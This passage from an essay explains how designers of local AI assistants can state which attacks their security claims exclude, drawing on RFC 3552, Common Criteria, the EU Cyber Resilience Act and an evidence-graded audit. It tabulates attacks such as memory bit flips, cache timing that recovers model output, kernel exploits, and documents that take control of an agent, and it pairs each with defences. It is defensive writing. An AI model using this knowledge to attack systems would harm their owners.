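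Anyone can test that claim by putting an unusual phrase into a conversation, logging in to the second account, searching every file that account can open for the phrase, and trying to connect to the server. The claim fails with llama.cpp's default settings because the server requires no key. The owner can then set a key and run the test again.

The tester also needs to know which attacks the claim excludes. If the designer has excluded cache timing and kernel exploits, a program that recovers the phrase by one of those methods does not disprove the claim, but it still exposes the owner's conversation. An owner who reads the claim without its exclusions will therefore overestimate the protection.

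### What standards bodies ask for

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, requires a security section in every document in its RFC series. IETF reviewers warn that the word "secure" is open to interpretation and ask authors to name the property they mean, such as confidentiality or protection against replayed messages.

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552; Rescorla and Korver, 2003) requires writers to describe which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)" and, among those in scope, which the design stops and which still work. A designer can therefore acknowledge a weakness without declaring it out of scope, for instance by putting prompt injection in scope and explaining that the agent's permission check limits the damage but does not prevent the attack.

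Authors should also describe the residual risk to the user once the defences are in place. Rescorla and Korver name several places it can come from, and each has a counterpart on the example machine:

- a related system fails, as when an attacker takes over the kernel;
- the designer's own code has a mistake, perhaps in the permission check;
- a protective technology breaks, as ECC did when it "corrected" a triple flip to the wrong value;
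- the design never dealt with the attack, which is usually true of cache timing.

Authors who rely on a lower layer for security have to specify which protections they expect from it and what the combined system then achieves. Instead of "We trust the operating system," they should write, for example, that the agent relies on the kernel to keep other accounts out of its memory and files, and on the owner to install kernel fixes.

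Rescorla and Korver's sample text on Unix passwords shows how much detail they want. It says that the login is secure only to the extent that attackers cannot guess or obtain a password of at most eight characters. It names two ways of obtaining one and adds that limits on repeated guessing work only against impatient attackers.

The default threat model in RFC 3552 suits local AI badly. It assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network but that the computers at either end have not been compromised. A local assistant runs entirely on one of those computers, so a designer who borrowed this assumption would exclude all four kinds of attack. RFC 3552 makes an exception where breaking into one system would compromise many others. An agent that holds the logins to an employer's network is more like that case than like an ordinary home assistant.

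They also warn that protocols designed for closed environments often end up on the open Internet, as thousands of Ollama servers have.

RFC 3552, published in 2003, is still in force. The IETF's *BCP 72*, the current statement of best practice, combines it with a later document on numeric identifiers in network protocols. Nir and Westerlund (2016) proposed a revision in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, but it expired. A later draft by Arkko and Farrell, announced in the IETF's *I-D Action* (2021), would have added compromised or malicious computers to the threat model. That draft would have helped designers of local AI more, but *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* lists it as expired too. Reviewers still rely on RFC 3552. In March 2026, Lonvick (2026) cited it when requesting a threat model for a draft on proxy settings.

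Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, separates the product under evaluation from its environment, as Chung and Badhe point out. The developer writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should counter and the assumptions about where it will run. Because evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them, the developer may make them only about the environment, not the product. So the designer of the example assistant could assume that the kernel is sound but not that the agent's own permission check works. The developer must also turn each assumption into an objective for the environment, so "the kernel is sound" would become an instruction to install kernel updates and restart the computer.

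### What EU law asks of people who sell software

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes part of this compulsory for "products with digital elements", which include software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that they must make the first report within 24 hours and complete it within 72, and that products already on sale are included. The rest of the law applies from 11 December 2027.

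The duty to inform users is part of that later stage. Annex II of the law, as excerpted on cyberresilienceact.eu, requires instructions that describe the product's intended purpose and security environment and give the date when security support ends. The instructions must also name any known or foreseeable circumstances of use, or of foreseeable misuse, that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks.

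Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that, under the Commission's guidance, manufacturers must tell users in the instructions about any assumption their risk assessment depends on, such as a secure network or a trained user. A company that assumes no hostile program runs beside its assistant would presumably have to tell buyers so. But the annex is less exact than RFC 3552 because it does not require a list of excluded attacks, and a seller could argue that RowHammer is not a "significant" risk in a home.

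Much local AI software is free and open source, and the law covers such software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Charging for the program counts as commercial activity. Charging more than cost for technical support, using a free program to make money from other services, or demanding personal data for unrelated purposes may also count. Regular releases and donations from companies do not make a project commercial by themselves. Organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards", and people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for have no duties under the law.

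The Commission published guidance on these rules on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Fermigier reads it as sparing individual contributors and projects that earn no money. In mid-September, the EU still had no harmonised technical standard for the law and no scheme for attesting the security of free software.

A company that sells an assistant built on llama.cpp will therefore have to give its customers this information, while volunteers who give the code away probably will not. The owner of the example machine installed several free programs separately, so there may be no manufacturer to ask.

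### An audit that grades its evidence

Chung and Badhe's audit of assistants built into operating systems includes a scale for how good the evidence behind a security statement is, which neither the IETF nor the EU annex provides. The auditor first defines what is under review as one task, with the software version, the data it draws on, everything it stores, its tools, its network routes and its updates. The auditor then scores five areas from 0 to 3: access to data, separation between contexts, retention, control of tools and remote processing, and accountability.

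A score of 0 requires positive evidence that a control is missing. If the auditor simply can't find out, the result is "undetermined". The evidence gets its own grade:

- E1 is a policy statement.
- E2 is a design for the particular feature, or a configuration the auditor can inspect.
- E3 is a record of the system running, or a finished evaluation with a stated scope.
- E4 is a set of tests that includes attempts to break the control, states what it covered and how uncertain the results are, and includes a repeat after changes.

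Level 1 needs at least E1, level 2 at least E2, and level 3 needs E4. The difference between E2 and E3 matters for hardware defences. For example, an owner whose machine had the motherboard flaw of December 2025 and who relied on the settings screen would have had E2 evidence for a defence that was not working early in startup.

Chung and Badhe applied the method to four products: Apple's on-device Foundation Models, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's AICore with the Gemini Nano model, and Microsoft Recall, which keeps a searchable store of screenshots. Of the 20 scores, 11 were level 1, three were level 2, none were level 3 and six were undetermined. All four products were undetermined in the tools and remote processing area, because the public documents don't make clear whether users are properly notified of some action or data route.

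Chung and Badhe scored the products' documentation and ran no tests, so a low score may mean that a vendor has protected users well but written little about it. Both work for Google, which makes one of the four products. A Google colleague who scored the products separately agreed on 19 of 20 items, but used the same guide, and 12 of those items fell in areas where all four products had the same result. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that people outside Google would reach the same scores.

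The method is more convincing than the scores. Suppose an assistant prepares its owner for a meeting and must not use certain private mail, which contains a marker phrase. In twelve runs, it has 48 opportunities to use forbidden items and never does. Chung and Badhe would still call the result inconclusive unless the tester had fixed the coverage beforehand and repeated the test after an update. A single use of a forbidden item would count as a failure.

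### A statement for the example machine

A vague statement for the example machine might read: "Your data never leaves your computer. Hardware attacks and compromised systems are out of scope." The owner cannot tell whether a malicious game makes the system "compromised", or whether a "hardware attack" requires physical access to the machine. The statement also includes no steps the owner can take.

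Some small projects already do better. Vocalance states what access an attacker would need and why it excludes that attacker. Ódinn's residual-risk statement says that no defence can undo an email an agent has sent or a purchase it has made.

A full statement also has to name the hardware. Suppose the example machine has a Ryzen 7000-series processor, SK Hynix DDR5 memory made in 2023, and an RTX 3060 graphics card running without ECC. The statement would open with its date (5 December 2026), the versions of the kernel, agent and model server, and the assistant's four claims: private conversations, an unaltered model, an agent that keeps to its permissions, and true logs. It would then list the exclusions.

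| Excluded attack | Access the attacker needs | Claims that fail | Best evidence and date | What the owner can do | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips in graphics memory | A program that can use the card | All four | The GeForge attack took over a computer through an RTX 3060 with the IOMMU off; GPUBreach got past the IOMMU on an RTX A6000 (both April 2026) | Turn on the IOMMU and keep unknown programs off the card | An attack on this card with the IOMMU on, or a new card |
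| Bit flips in main memory | Any program on the machine | All four | Phoenix took over a Ryzen 7000 PC in 109 seconds (September 2025) | Install firmware that turns on Mixed Refresh Mode | An attack that defeats this mode, or the owner turning it off |
| Cache timing of the model's text | A program that can read the weights file or query the server | Private conversations | Gao and colleagues rebuilt answers with about one character in 20 wrong, on Intel processors (2025) | Load the weights without mapping the file, restrict who can read it, and set a server key | A test on AMD processors, or an update that changes how the server loads models |
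| Speculative-execution leaks | Any program on the machine | Private conversations, including the memory store if its key leaks | *TONTOU* read kernel memory on an older Ryzen, and AMD lists this generation as affected (August 2026) | Install kernel and firmware updates, then restart | A new attack on this processor with no fix |
| Kernel exploit | Any program, or for some flaws a network connection | All four | Copy Fail, on the US list of exploited flaws since 1 May 2026 | Update and restart promptly; run unknown code in a virtual machine | An unpatched flaw that works over the network, or the end of kernel updates |
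| Firmware exploit | Control of the kernel, or physical access | All four, even after reinstalling the system | LoJax (2018) and the motherboard flaw of December 2025 | Install firmware updates and keep secure boot on | A flaw in this motherboard, or the end of its updates |
| Hostile program under the owner's account | The owner runs it | All four, although a closed memory store stays encrypted | llama.cpp's manual shows a server that needs no key by default (August 2026) | Run unknown programs in a virtual machine | A new skill, plugin or other program from an unknown author |
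| Hostile person sharing the assistant | Requests to the agent or server | Private conversations and permissions | Addagada detected cached prompts by timing on a desktop-class chip (2026) | Give each person a separate account, agent and server | A relative starting to use the assistant, or the owner opening the port |

The table notes where the tested hardware differs from the owner's. The best evidence on cache timing comes from Intel processors, and the attack that got past the IOMMU used a workstation card. An owner may reasonably treat those rows as less certain than the row on main memory, where the tests used a processor of the same generation and memory from the same maker.

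A designer who can't know each owner's hardware can publish the general table with its conditions. An installer could then check each computer's graphics card, kernel version and IOMMU setting, and remove the rows that don't apply.

### Why an exclusion needs a date

In July 2025 Nvidia advised owners to turn on ECC. According to The Next Web, this was correct for the attacks that existed at the time. A designer could fairly have written then that RowHammer on graphics cards was out of scope because ECC stopped it.

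The sentence was still true in April 2026, since GPUBreach worked only with ECC off. It became false in August, when Nvidia issued a new security notice on the 21st and GPUThor appeared on the 25th. Someone who reads the sentence in December cannot tell whether the designer wrote it before or after that. If the designer had added "as of July 2025; review if anyone gains root with ECC on", GPUThor would have triggered a review. The advice to turn on ECC would have stayed, but for the weaker reason that ECC makes the attack harder.

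The sentence also needed to name the hardware, because it was never true of a card without ECC, such as the one in the worked statement.

Exclusions should therefore be recorded where someone can revise them. In a discussion at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, Jones (2026) suggested attaching the security analysis to a standard and updating the analysis without reissuing the standard. The same arrangement would suit an assistant, because its threat model may need to change when its code does not.

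Microsoft's 2024 redesign of Recall changed how users opt in, how the system isolates the data, and who can reach it. Chung and Badhe argue that the auditor should write a new record after such a release, because the old scores describe a different product.

A date does no good if nobody is watching for the events. The EU's requirement to publish the end of support will help, because owners will know when the manufacturer will stop watching for them.

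### Which exclusions matter most in practice?

The most likely threats to the example machine are a hostile program that the owner installs, a document that takes control of the agent, and a model server that strangers can reach. Attackers already look for such servers and found one company's decoys within hours.

Kernel exploits come next. In 2026, CISA added Copy Fail and three other Linux kernel flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, which is strong evidence that someone has exploited them, though not necessarily against people at home.

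RowHammer and the processor side channels should rank below these. Antipov found no confirmed RowHammer attack on a real victim as of late October 2026, and the two groups that read model text through the cache did so on their own test machines. Of these attacks, watching the embedding table deserves the most attention because it needs no special hardware fault and the owner can prevent it with one setting.

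The order above could be wrong about the rarest attacks, because an attack's absence from a list of software flaws is weaker evidence than its presence would be. An attacker who times a shared cache leaves little for an investigator to find, and such a list may never include behaviour that processor makers regard as normal.

It does agree with what the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September, but good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. The agency could count only attacks that someone noticed. Even so, an owner with one free evening should install updates, restart the machine, set a server key and create a separate account before considering memory refresh rates.

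Some owners need the table's rows in a different order. Chung and Badhe mention people who live with an abuser who may share the computer and be able to search the assistant's history without any exploit. The last row matters most for these people. Journalists, doctors and lawyers may face someone with the legal power to compel access to the machine, which the table does not cover. People whose conversations are valuable enough to justify weeks of an attacker's work should also take side channels more seriously than the average owner.

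### Is it wise to publish exclusions?

Exclusions can excuse poor work. A developer who labels a problem "out of scope" no longer has to fix it, and llama.cpp's policy excludes flaws in the tools that can run commands on the owner's machine. The Common Criteria rule partly addresses this by forbidding assumptions about the product itself. Similarly, Chung and Badhe do not let an auditor improve a whole task's score by drawing the boundary around a smaller part of it, and they allow no claim about the whole task while a path to another component is unresolved.

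The worked table's column on what the owner can do provides another check. If the answer there is a setting that the developer controls, the developer should consider changing the default. For example, the developer can change whether the weights file is mapped into memory by default, but cannot repair a weak memory cell by changing a setting. Mapping the file saves time and memory, which makes the present default defensible, but a developer who keeps it should give that reason and not list the resulting leak under "hardware side channels".

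Listing the attacks in the table should give attackers little help, because researchers or vendors have already described all of them in public. Rescorla and Korver reproduce an older argument about whether disclosure helps attackers, which concerned mail servers announcing their software version. People in favour of announcing it replied that securing a server protects it better than hiding which software it runs, and that reasoning is convincing for the listed attacks too. It does not cover a newly found flaw without a fix, which the developer should report privately first. Dirty Frag showed what can go wrong when someone breaks an embargo on such a flaw.

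The table completed for one machine is also more sensitive than the general one, because an intruder could learn from it which card the computer has, whether the IOMMU is on and how old the kernel is. The designer should publish the general table, and the owner should keep the completed copy private.

Most owners probably won't read the statement, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Users' poor understanding of security information is one of the stated reasons for the EU law. But other people do read such documents, such as developers who build on a model server and reviewers who compare products, and they can act for owners who don't.

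For everyone else, the program has to show the warning when the owner makes the decision. llama.cpp's manual has a warning about the server's command tools, but an owner who copies a command from a forum will not see it. Chung and Badhe make the same distinction when they grade notices. They treat a design for a warning as evidence that the developer planned one, and only a record from a running system as evidence that it reached the user. Requiring the owner to set a key before the server opens its port to the network would protect more people than a well-written paragraph about the danger.
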